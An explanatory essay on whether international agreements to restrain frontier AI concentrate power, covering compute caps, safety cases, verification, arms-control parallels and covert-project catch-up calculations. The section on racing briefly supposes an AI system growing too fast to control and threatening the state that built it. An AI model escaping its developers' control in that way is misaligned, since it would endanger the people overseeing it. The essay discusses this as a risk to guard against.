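# Do international AI agreements between rival states concentrate power and centralise development?

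## What the question means and why it is asked now

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements under which states would slow, cap or halt their development. The drafters mainly fear that developers will build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work) before anyone knows how to control it.

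If states that distrust each other agree to restrain AI development, somebody must have the power to decide who may build what and to enforce that decision. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, broadly supports restraint, but in his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* he warned that many versions of international restraint "tend to concentrate power and centralize AI development".

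The question became more practical in 2026. Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue on AI, and on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for limits, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### What an agreement would restrict

Most proposals begin with compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI. Training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and the supply chain for the specialised chips that perform them has few companies. Inspectors can therefore count compute, which they cannot do with ideas.

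*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most regulate any model whose training exceeds a set number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while those in the drafts for international agreements range from 10²⁵ down to 10²¹, one ten-thousandth as much.

Whether a treaty concentrates power depends more on what it allows above its compute threshold than on where it sets that threshold. Some drafts impose a single set of requirements, such as safety tests, on every developer that crosses it. Others add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may build, and a few add another above which nobody may build at all. In Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, only the joint laboratory may build from 10²³ FLOP, and the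 ban begins at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So of two treaties that both "cap compute at 10²³", one could leave the world with a dozen frontier developers and the other with only one.

A cap on training compute slows AI progress without stopping it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a hypothetical pact between the NATO states and China, and points out that better training data and algorithms would keep raising capability under a fixed cap. Proposals therefore often cover chips, research on more efficient methods, and release (whether a developer may put a finished model into use), as well as training runs. Research is the hardest of these to police because the infrastructure it needs is much less conspicuous than a data centre.

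States may have different reasons to consider such a pact. Scholefield and colleagues report the standard case for acting internationally: harms from AI cross borders, the chip supply chain is global, and states that compete without any agreement may neglect safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the danger that AI systems could become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. A government that doubts this danger could still have a reason to sign. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that if other nuclear-armed or hostile states come to see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may take extreme preventive action, whether or not the AI could really deliver dominance.

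Restraint also delays whatever benefits more capable AI would bring. Finke says this is why most proposals would eventually lift the limits.

### The vocabulary

*Capability restraint* means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI. It can be temporary, as when drivers slow down in fog and speed up once it lifts. Carlsmith's earlier *Paths and waystations in AI safety* treats restraint as the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. On that reading, a society can have this ability without yet using it.

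*Greenlighting* means approving the next step of AI development once someone has judged it safe enough, as a building inspector approves the foundations before the builder starts on the walls. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes something close to this for AI developers, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

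A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the developer gives the inspector to show that a system or a next step is safe enough. For the foundations of a house, it would be the soil tests, the load calculations and the reasoning from them to the conclusion that the house will stand.

The inspector's power depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One researcher, Righetti, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and so looks for tests that would persuade them and the public. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. A body that must approve every step has far more say over AI than one that must prove danger before it can intervene, even if both employ the same experts and run the same tests.

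*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For example, boxers weigh in before a fight while the opponent's team watches the scales.

*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same compute. A competitor who learned them could improve its own models without buying more compute. A safety case for a new model may have to describe such methods, and under an agreement between rival states, one of its readers may work for the other side.

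### Few developers, few deciders, few enforcers

People who say an agreement would "concentrate" AI can mean different things. They may mean *centralised development*, where one project or very few build frontier AI. They may mean *concentrated decision power*, where a few states or bodies decide what AI development everyone may do. Or they may mean *concentrated enforcement power*, where a few states or bodies can compel the others to comply.

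Power over a technology can be concentrated while its development stays spread across firms, as in US civil aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration decides which aircraft may fly but builds none, and several manufacturers compete to supply them and keep their designs from one another. Carlsmith holds up this arrangement as a model for regulating AI inside a single country. The agency can ground an aircraft because a national government with courts and police backs it. Rival states have no such government above them, so an AI treaty has to rely on its parties for enforcement or go without it.

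Production can be concentrated without anyone deciding that it should be. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips because the work is so difficult and expensive that hardly anyone else can do it. No treaty reserved that business for ASML or barred competitors.

The power to enforce an agreement can also be distributed differently from the power to decide its terms. Suppose that a hundred states vote on a compute cap, one vote each, but only two of them could cut off a violator's chips or disable its data centres. The cap would constrain the other ninety-eight more than those two, because each of the two could be punished only by the other. A treaty can also be designed to spread enforcement power more widely. Finke describes schemes in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development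 by withholding a key. A weak signatory would then have as much power to stop development as a strong one, even if a single laboratory did all of it.

The remedy for concentration depends on whether power or development is concentrated. Licensing ten more companies would not remove two governments' veto over all of them, and a sole developer would still be the only one if every state had a vote.

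### Compared with what?

Carlsmith writes "tend to" rather than "must", which makes the claim weaker but also harder to test. A single agreement that left many developers at work would not refute it, because the claim is about the usual effect of such agreements. Testing it also requires comparing how concentrated power is under an agreement with how concentrated it would have been without one, and researchers can observe only one of these outcomes.

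Whether an agreement concentrates power depends on what would have happened without it, so the outcome alone cannot settle the question. Suppose five developers share 100 units of compute. The largest has 50, and the other four have 50 between them. Their governments agree to freeze everyone's compute at its current level, and some years later the largest developer still holds half. If the leader would otherwise have turned its lead into revenue and tripled its compute while the others doubled theirs, it would have held 150 units out of 250, or 60 per cent, and the freeze prevented concentration. If the leader would instead have doubled its compute while the others tripled theirs, its share would have fallen to 100 out of 250, or 40 per cent, and the freeze kept it larger than it would have been.

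A freeze preserves existing inequality, which can be unfair even if the inequality does not grow. The complaint that a treaty locks in the leaders therefore needs different evidence from the complaint that it concentrates power.

The comparison can also give different results for different kinds of power. In the invented case, the freeze leaves the shares of compute unchanged but creates a body that decides when the freeze ends and for whom, so decision power becomes more concentrated while development does not. Duration also matters, because a cap with no provision for ending or relaxing it could hold a temporary ranking of developers in place for decades. Finke examined eight past agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none that named conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly provide for a single state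 that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a fixed period for an AI agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap.

Even without an international agreement, AI development is not unrestricted, because the United States already limits which chips China, its main rival, may use. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

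### No such agreement exists yet

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training compute, chips, research or release of frontier AI. Several recent AI accords could be mistaken for one. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no such limits. In mid-November 2026 the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), it commits them to protecting sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains, which secures AI development without restraining it. The US–China dialogue exists to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to both governments' wording as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

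The closest thing to a limit on AI between the United States and China concerns weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in written statements from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would continue regardless. Multilateral talks have also been slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a UN conference on autonomous weapons, a far narrower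 subject than frontier AI, ended on 21 November with a two-year extension of the talks and no commitment to binding rules.

The evidence on the question is therefore indirect. Past treaties show what rival states have accepted and who ended up holding the power, so they can establish that an arrangement is possible, but not that AI would go the same way. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* lists differences from nuclear technology that bear on concentration. AI work is harder for outsiders to detect than nuclear tests and missile deployments, and more actors can enter the field. The strategic value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas AI's value has no obvious plateau. Some of these differences have opposing effects. Easier entry should make a small club of developers harder to maintain,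 while poorer visibility may lead states to demand a more intrusive inspectorate. The evidence also has a selection problem. Powerful states are bound only by treaties they agreed to join, so if those treaties favour them, that partly reflects which drafts they would accept. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state had signed it, so it binds none of them.

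A coherent draft agreement with many developers and dispersed voting power would be enough to show that an agreement can be designed to avoid concentration. It would be little evidence of whether the United States or China would sign it, or of how much of the draft would remain after they negotiated.

Public reactions are even weaker evidence, because they reflect what officials and executives chose to say in a particular month. According to *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an opinion piece in Il Giornale, Trump dismissed global rules at the Shenzhen summit and immediately afterwards spoke of common guardrails with China. Executives who propose thresholds stand to gain or lose money depending on where those thresholds are set.

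The same three questions apply to every case, from the nuclear treaties to the 2026 drafts. Who may develop the technology? Who decides what everyone may do with it? Who can enforce that decision? Each question needs an answer for the world with the agreement and another for the most likely world without it.

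## The argument that distrust pushes development into fewer hands

A treaty that permanently stopped frontier AI development would need inspectors to catch violators, but no one to judge whether a new system was safe. Carlsmith, writing for himself and not for Anthropic, doubts that such a stop could last for decades, because many actors could eventually build dangerous AI, a new government could pull a major country out, and states would struggle to check each other's research on algorithms. He would prefer a temporary slowdown, used for safety research on real AI systems, with each further stage of development approved once it met a standard. Much of his worry about concentration is about who would give that approval.

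### A regulator at home

Within one country, he would have a government body judge each company's safety case before any potentially dangerous step, as in aviation. The body would hire neutral staff and forbid them to pass one company's methods to another, so no company would have to merge or publish its research. Any company that met the standard could continue development.

That number could be small. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, warns that safety rules could leave the most powerful AI to groups rich enough to train their own models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. It recommends supporting open-source development instead. If the warning is right, domestic rules can concentrate development even without a foreign rival. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who claims only that a domestic regulator does not *require* a single developer.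 He also concedes that a real scheme would have to keep companies from capturing their regulator.

### A safety case with a rival among its readers

Suppose a US developer has found a training method that reaches a given capability with a third of the usual compute, and wants to use it for its next model. Under a treaty, it must first convince an international body that the training run is safe. Some of the assessors are Chinese, because Beijing would not accept the body's verdicts otherwise.

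The assessors ask how the new model will differ from the last one, since evidence about the old model may not apply to one trained differently. An honest answer describes the new training method. The description may fill only a few pages, but the developer cannot take back what an assessor learns from it.

If the developer redacts those pages, the assessors may have no grounds for approval. If it insists on American assessors, China has to accept an American judgement of an American model. If it hands the pages over, the US government has to assume that Chinese laboratories will soon have the method. Screening assessors by nationality would not solve this, because Carlsmith also considers staff who secretly work for the other side. A Chinese developer would face the same problem with American assessors, although the side with the better algorithms has more to lose.

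Leaks also happen within countries, but when an official leaks one American company's methods to another, the damage is mostly commercial and a court can punish the official. Methods leaked to a foreign adversary may end up in a secret project run by a government that will protect the leaker.

The strength of this argument depends on whether assessors need the secrets. Carlsmith asks readers to "suppose that evaluating this safety case requires access to tons of sensitive IP" (intellectual property), and does not try to prove it. The supposition is more plausible for decisions made before a training run than for those made after it. An assessor can test whether a finished model will help a user make a pathogen by putting questions to it, without knowing how it was trained. Before training there is no model to question, so the assessor has to rely on the developer's plans and on what happened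 with earlier models. A treaty that put most of its checks after training could require developers to disclose fewer secrets, but dangerous models might then exist before anyone had assessed them. Technical methods may also let an assessor confirm a claim without seeing the secret behind it.

An assessor who leaks developers' secrets does little extra damage if foreign spies can already get at them. Carlsmith grants this, but expects national security officials would still find open sharing very hard to accept.

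### The same problem in arms control

Arms control has struggled for a century with inspectors who learn too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that can arm in secret and a rival that watches it and can respond with sanctions, an attack or its own arms build-up.

Inspections raise τ, the probability of detecting a violation. A deal needs τ to be high enough that cheating is not worthwhile, and this minimum is higher if a state that cheated could arm quickly or gain a lot. But inspectors also notice things unrelated to compliance, such as where a base is weak, which their government could use in a war. Above some maximum value of τ, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the deal. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

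In the model, distrust alone does not prevent an agreement. If inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is the other information that inspections reveal.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most vivid case. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed these inspections even though, as investigators later established, it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, which would have required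 intrusive inspections to verify. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down.

Negotiators have sometimes avoided the problem by narrowing the inspection. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones, and the treaty followed. This is a reason to ask how little an AI evaluation could disclose and still be sufficient, before concluding that it must expose everything.

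Coe and Vaynman also consider a neutral monitor that could see everything but report only whether a state was complying. This would remove the problem in principle, but a state may suspect the monitor of bias, or of having the adversary's spies on its staff, as reportedly happened with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Carlsmith has a similar worry about the staff of an AI evaluation body.

AI might be a harder case than the model implies. In the model, inspections affect how a conflict would go but not how fast a cheating state can arm. Leaked algorithms would help a state cheat faster, so each extra disclosure could require still closer inspection.

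Their evidence gives less support to the other half of Carlsmith's argument, that distrust leads to concentration. In the model, states reach no agreement when no level of inspection is workable. The interwar powers distrusted one another, and each kept building its own air force rather than merging it with the others. Iraq is a partial exception because the dispute ended in an American-led invasion, a blunt form of concentrated enforcement. Distrust would lead to a concentrated AI agreement only if states wanted restraint enough to prefer such an agreement to none.

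### How long a secret project would need

Carlsmith expects leaked methods to go straight into covert projects and shorten the time for which a pause can last. A short calculation gives a sense of how much time is at stake. Suppose the leading developer pauses while a covert project carries on with a share *s* of the leader's compute. Both start with the same algorithms, but the covert project keeps improving its own and gets *g* times as much out of its compute each year. After *t* years, its compute is worth *s* × *g*ᵗ of the leader's. It draws level when that product reaches 1, which happens after

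*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*) years.

Carlsmith assumes that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, so *g* is about 2.8. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute then catches up in about 2.2 years, and one with a hundredth in about 4.4. His rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated the halving time at 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, the project with a tenth of the compute would need between 15 months and four years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 for *g*.

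Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. It measured how much the score rose with compute among models that shared a training recipe, and attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Its central estimate was a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency a year, which would cut the covert project's catch-up time from 2.2 years to 1.3. But the paper had only three families of models from which to estimate the effect of compute, and the estimated yearly gain ranged from a factor of 1 (no progress, so the covert project never catches up) to 50 (it catches up in seven months), depending on the family.

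In February 2026, one of the same researchers, Anson Ho, gave a personal best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His estimate was meant to cover all of training, including the later stages that most estimates capture poorly, and he credits much of the gain to better data. The highest figure here is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper tracks the smallest training run so far to reach each level of capability. That is close to what a covert project would attempt, since it would be trying to match a result that somebody else had already achieved.

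Other work suggests that a small project would improve more slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from a few innovations whose benefits grow with compute, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to estimate that a developer whose training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have doubled its efficiency only about every 13 months, with nearly all of that gain coming from the transformer.

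| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP) | 1.9 | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Carlsmith | 2.8 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI (personal best guess) | 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

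The slowest row needs some caution because, as Epoch AI points out, Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at or below about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Also, a covert project with a tenth of a frontier developer's compute would not be small in absolute terms, so it might lose little of the benefit of scale, though one with a thousandth could lose much more.

The formula also assumes that the covert project has the leader's algorithms from the first day. If its own methods need *a* times as much compute for the same result, the time becomes ln(*a*/*s*) / ln(*g*). In the invented case above, the American method cut compute needs to a third, so *a* = 3 for a project without it. With a tenth of the leader's compute and Carlsmith's rate of progress, that project needs about 3.3 years, or 2.2 years if an assessor leaks the method. A leak from a single safety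 case could therefore shorten a safe pause by about a year, or by about seven months if *g* is 6.

Several other assumptions could push the result either way:

- The leader stands completely still. If the treaty lets it take approved steps, the covert project has further to go.
- The covert project never gains or loses chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. A project that could keep renewing its hardware on a fixed budget would cut 2.2 years to about 1.8.
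- Algorithms improve at the same rate as before the pause. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow them, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments. Automated AI research could have the opposite effect.
- Matching the leader's training compute is enough. A real project also needs compute for experiments and for running the finished model, and it has to hide all of it.

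Someone must also want to run such a project, which Carlsmith does not think is inevitable. In his example, which uses invented odds, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. A country that expects its rival to hold back would then add 40 percentage points of risk by rushing ahead, and might well prefer to wait. But it has to believe that the rival is waiting too, and secret work on algorithms is hard to rule out. Suspicion alone may do damage, because Washington would have reason to withhold its safety case if it thought a covert Chinese project was likely, even if none existed.

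### Sharing, stopping or imposing

If rivals cannot agree on an assessor they all trust to read their safety cases, they could show one another their methods, which would leave an assessor with nothing to leak to them. Carlsmith thinks the leading country's security agencies would resist, because the country would lose its algorithmic lead. Open sharing would also make it easier for methods to reach covert projects.

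It is less clear that sharing concentrates development. Carlsmith counts a large international coalition that shares all its intellectual property as one way of centralising development in a single project. But sharing most helps the parties with the worst algorithms, which might become serious developers for the first time. The coalition's members would end up with one project only if they also merged their laboratories. Some proposals include such a merger, while others combine open research with separate projects. Countries outside the coalition, however, could face a group of developers that share everything only with each other.

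The parties could instead give up greenlighting and stop development. Nobody would submit a safety case, and no developer could lawfully pull ahead of another. Decision power would then lie with whoever could end the stop. Each signatory would have a veto if ending it required unanimous consent, but if only Washington and Beijing had to agree, everyone else would depend on those two governments. Carlsmith objects mainly on practical grounds. He expects states to be less willing to adopt a stop with no way forward, and doubts that they could maintain it for long.

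Third, one country or coalition could impose limits on its adversaries without letting them review its own work. It could keep its secrets because no adversary would sit on the body that reviews its safety cases. This would concentrate power in every relevant sense. The country or coalition would decide what others may build and force them to comply, and if it continued its own development, it might be the only one at the frontier. Carlsmith does not recommend this approach, and his central concerns include plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces restraint through AI-powered military dominance.

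These are not the only options. Carlsmith also mentions AI-assisted verification, more thoroughly neutral evaluators and arrangements that nobody has thought of yet. Two cruder schemes would also avoid the need to read secrets. States could agree in advance on a compute cap that rises on fixed dates, so inspectors would only have to count chips. Or each government could approve its own developers under common standards while rivals checked only their compute. Both schemes would leave many developers in business. But the rising cap would let the next stage begin on schedule even if it was dangerous, and a government approving its own national champion would be tempted to apply the standards leniently.

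The argument is strongest as a narrower claim, that rival states will find it hard to keep their methods secret and also get a safety verdict that both sides believe. Whether development ends up in fewer hands depends on which of these two goals they give up, and how. If they share their methods but keep separate laboratories, development will not necessarily become more concentrated.

### Inspectors who must find ever smaller projects

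Carlsmith also expects concentration because somebody has to detect violations and stop them, even if the parties solve the problem of evaluation. Governments already impose export controls, and some have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes. He expects restraint on frontier AI to require more elaborate and intrusive measures, because they would have to overcome very strong commercial and geopolitical incentives, including those of great powers. Such measures would bring new risks of abuse.

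Under the catch-up formula, inspectors have to find smaller covert projects the longer a pause lasts. To keep covert projects from matching the leader for *T* years, they have to find every project with more than 1/*g*ᵀ of the leader's compute. At Carlsmith's rate, that threshold is about an eighth of the leader's compute for two years and about half a per cent for five. If *g* is 6, the five-year threshold is roughly one part in 8,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring has to be large from the start or expand over time.

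If a state doubted that its inspectors could find such small projects, it might ask them to police research as well. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much more frightening than monitoring chips. If Forethought is right that efficiency improves more slowly when compute stays fixed, a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer and states would have less need to restrict research. The disagreement over *g* therefore matters for how much power inspectors would have, as well as for how long a pause could last.

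A large inspectorate does not have to belong to one state. Carlsmith suggests that parties might build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each could destroy the other's if cooperation collapsed. This would divide enforcement power between the United States and China, but it would give none to a signatory without the missiles or cyber weapons to carry out such an attack.

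### What Carlsmith leaves open

His warning is about collective restraint between states, and he says it applies less to other kinds of restraint. A company that drops out of the race needs no authority over its competitors. Neither does a developer that uses up its lead by slowing down to work on safety, although racing to build that lead can concentrate power. Domestic regulation also worries him less.

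Even for international agreements, he leaves open whether the net effect is more concentration. A pause might give countries time to build checks and balances before more capable systems arrive. Designers could divide oversight among independent bodies, require transparency, and set dates on which powers expire. But he notes that the distribution of power could get worse during a pause, whereas technical knowledge about safety is unlikely to go backwards.

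He also accepts that AI development can concentrate power in companies and governments with no agreement in place. He suggests that an agreement might even reduce that risk by helping to keep any single country from trying to seize military supremacy.

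## How concentrated AI becomes without an agreement

AI compute has become highly concentrated without any treaty. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Their combined share has been falling and is smaller than that of any one of the largest American owners. It is lower than the 10 per cent above partly because it counts chips by who owns them, not where they ended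 up.

The chips come from even fewer companies. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

There is no agreed list of frontier developers. Epoch AI tracks OpenAI, Anthropic and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta in the United States, and counts six leading AI firms in China, which earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on other companies for most of their compute: OpenAI on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and its competitor Google. Frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years. It estimates capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year.

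The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than these figures suggest. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that draws on Stanford's report and a public leaderboard, put the performance gap at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. It also reports 2025 private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Both comparisons are rough, because a leaderboard can miss differences that matter in harder work and private investment leaves out state funding. But if the performance gap is close to that small, China has kept up with far less compute.

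The lead among AI developers also changed hands often between 2024 and mid-2026 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A competitive field can still be closed to almost all newcomers. Airbus and Boeing compete hard for airliner sales, but a new competitor would need many billions of dollars and years of work. Competition among a few AI developers helps their customers, who can switch, and makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead, but it does little for a country that has no developer and few chips.

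### The case that competition spreads power

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are one reason to expect power to spread. The fast.ai essay on "dislightenment" recommended open development for this reason. Some open models also need relatively little hardware. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

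Leading developers may also find it hard to keep their methods secret. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Rendall et al. also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Many groups might try, since a 2020 survey they cite found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries.

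But open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and how much that delay matters depends on how AI develops. If progress is steady, a model from several months ago gives its users most of what the leading model offers. If the leading model can greatly speed up work on its own successor, a lead of several months could become too large for others to close.

Compute also limits what a country can do with a downloaded model, so open models spread knowledge more evenly than the capacity to use it. If the United States and China had the same model and each used all its compute to run it, the United States could run about seven times as many copies.

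### What trying to win would do

A government might try to build superintelligence before its rivals do. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They adopt two assumptions from advocates of the race without defending them: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. On those assumptions, a state would have to get past three dangers to win.

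- **War.** A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip plants before it finished. It might hold off if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. But a rival that thinks it can win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.
- **Loss of control.** A system could give one state a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew so fast that nobody else could keep up. Methods of control would then have very little time to keep up either. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower would also be a threat to the state that built it.
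- **Concentrated power.** Even if the state avoided war and kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They might be one company, one project leader or part of the security services. A coup would be far easier, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

Racing makes the last danger worse because the state has to work quickly, in secret and without public debate. Katzke and Futerman also expect that strict protection against spies would centralise the project. Carlsmith's worry about secrets therefore also applies without an agreement, because a racing government may move its best researchers into one closed project for fear of leaks.

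Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the winner of the race gaining a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually, they expect the gains to spread across borders and other states to keep rough military parity. Their argument is therefore strongest against people who want to race because they think the winner would dominate, and much weaker as a forecast of where today's commercial competition will lead.

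Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control, but the first danger they list is that the United States could lose the race. They mention concentrated power only in passing, when they say an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. They are more useful on whether a race is under way. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which seems unlikely for a government set on winning. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could start one.

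Two rivals might also hold back with very little enforcement. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* points on average from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine.

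Much depends on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If it were 9, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman keep the number low because they think the three dangers would spoil the victory. An official who thinks the dangers are manageable would choose a higher number and could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

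### Restraint imposed by one side

The US government already restrains AI development in China through export controls on advanced chips. China has no vote on these controls and does not review American models in return.

China is short of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

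Much of Huawei's disadvantage against Nvidia comes from high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it roughly a hundred times as much computing power in total. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory by smuggling in ten times its domestic supply, it would produce only a ninth as much computing power.

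These numbers do not show how much of the gap is due to the controls. China's share could also have fallen because American companies were spending so heavily. Smugglers also evade the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom. This uncertainty is a concern for any agreement based on counting chips, although inspectors inside the country would have more evidence than trade records alone.

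The controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are, since the reported performance gap shrank while the controls were in force. They also depend on one government's policy. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under certain conditions, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules again. If the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls.

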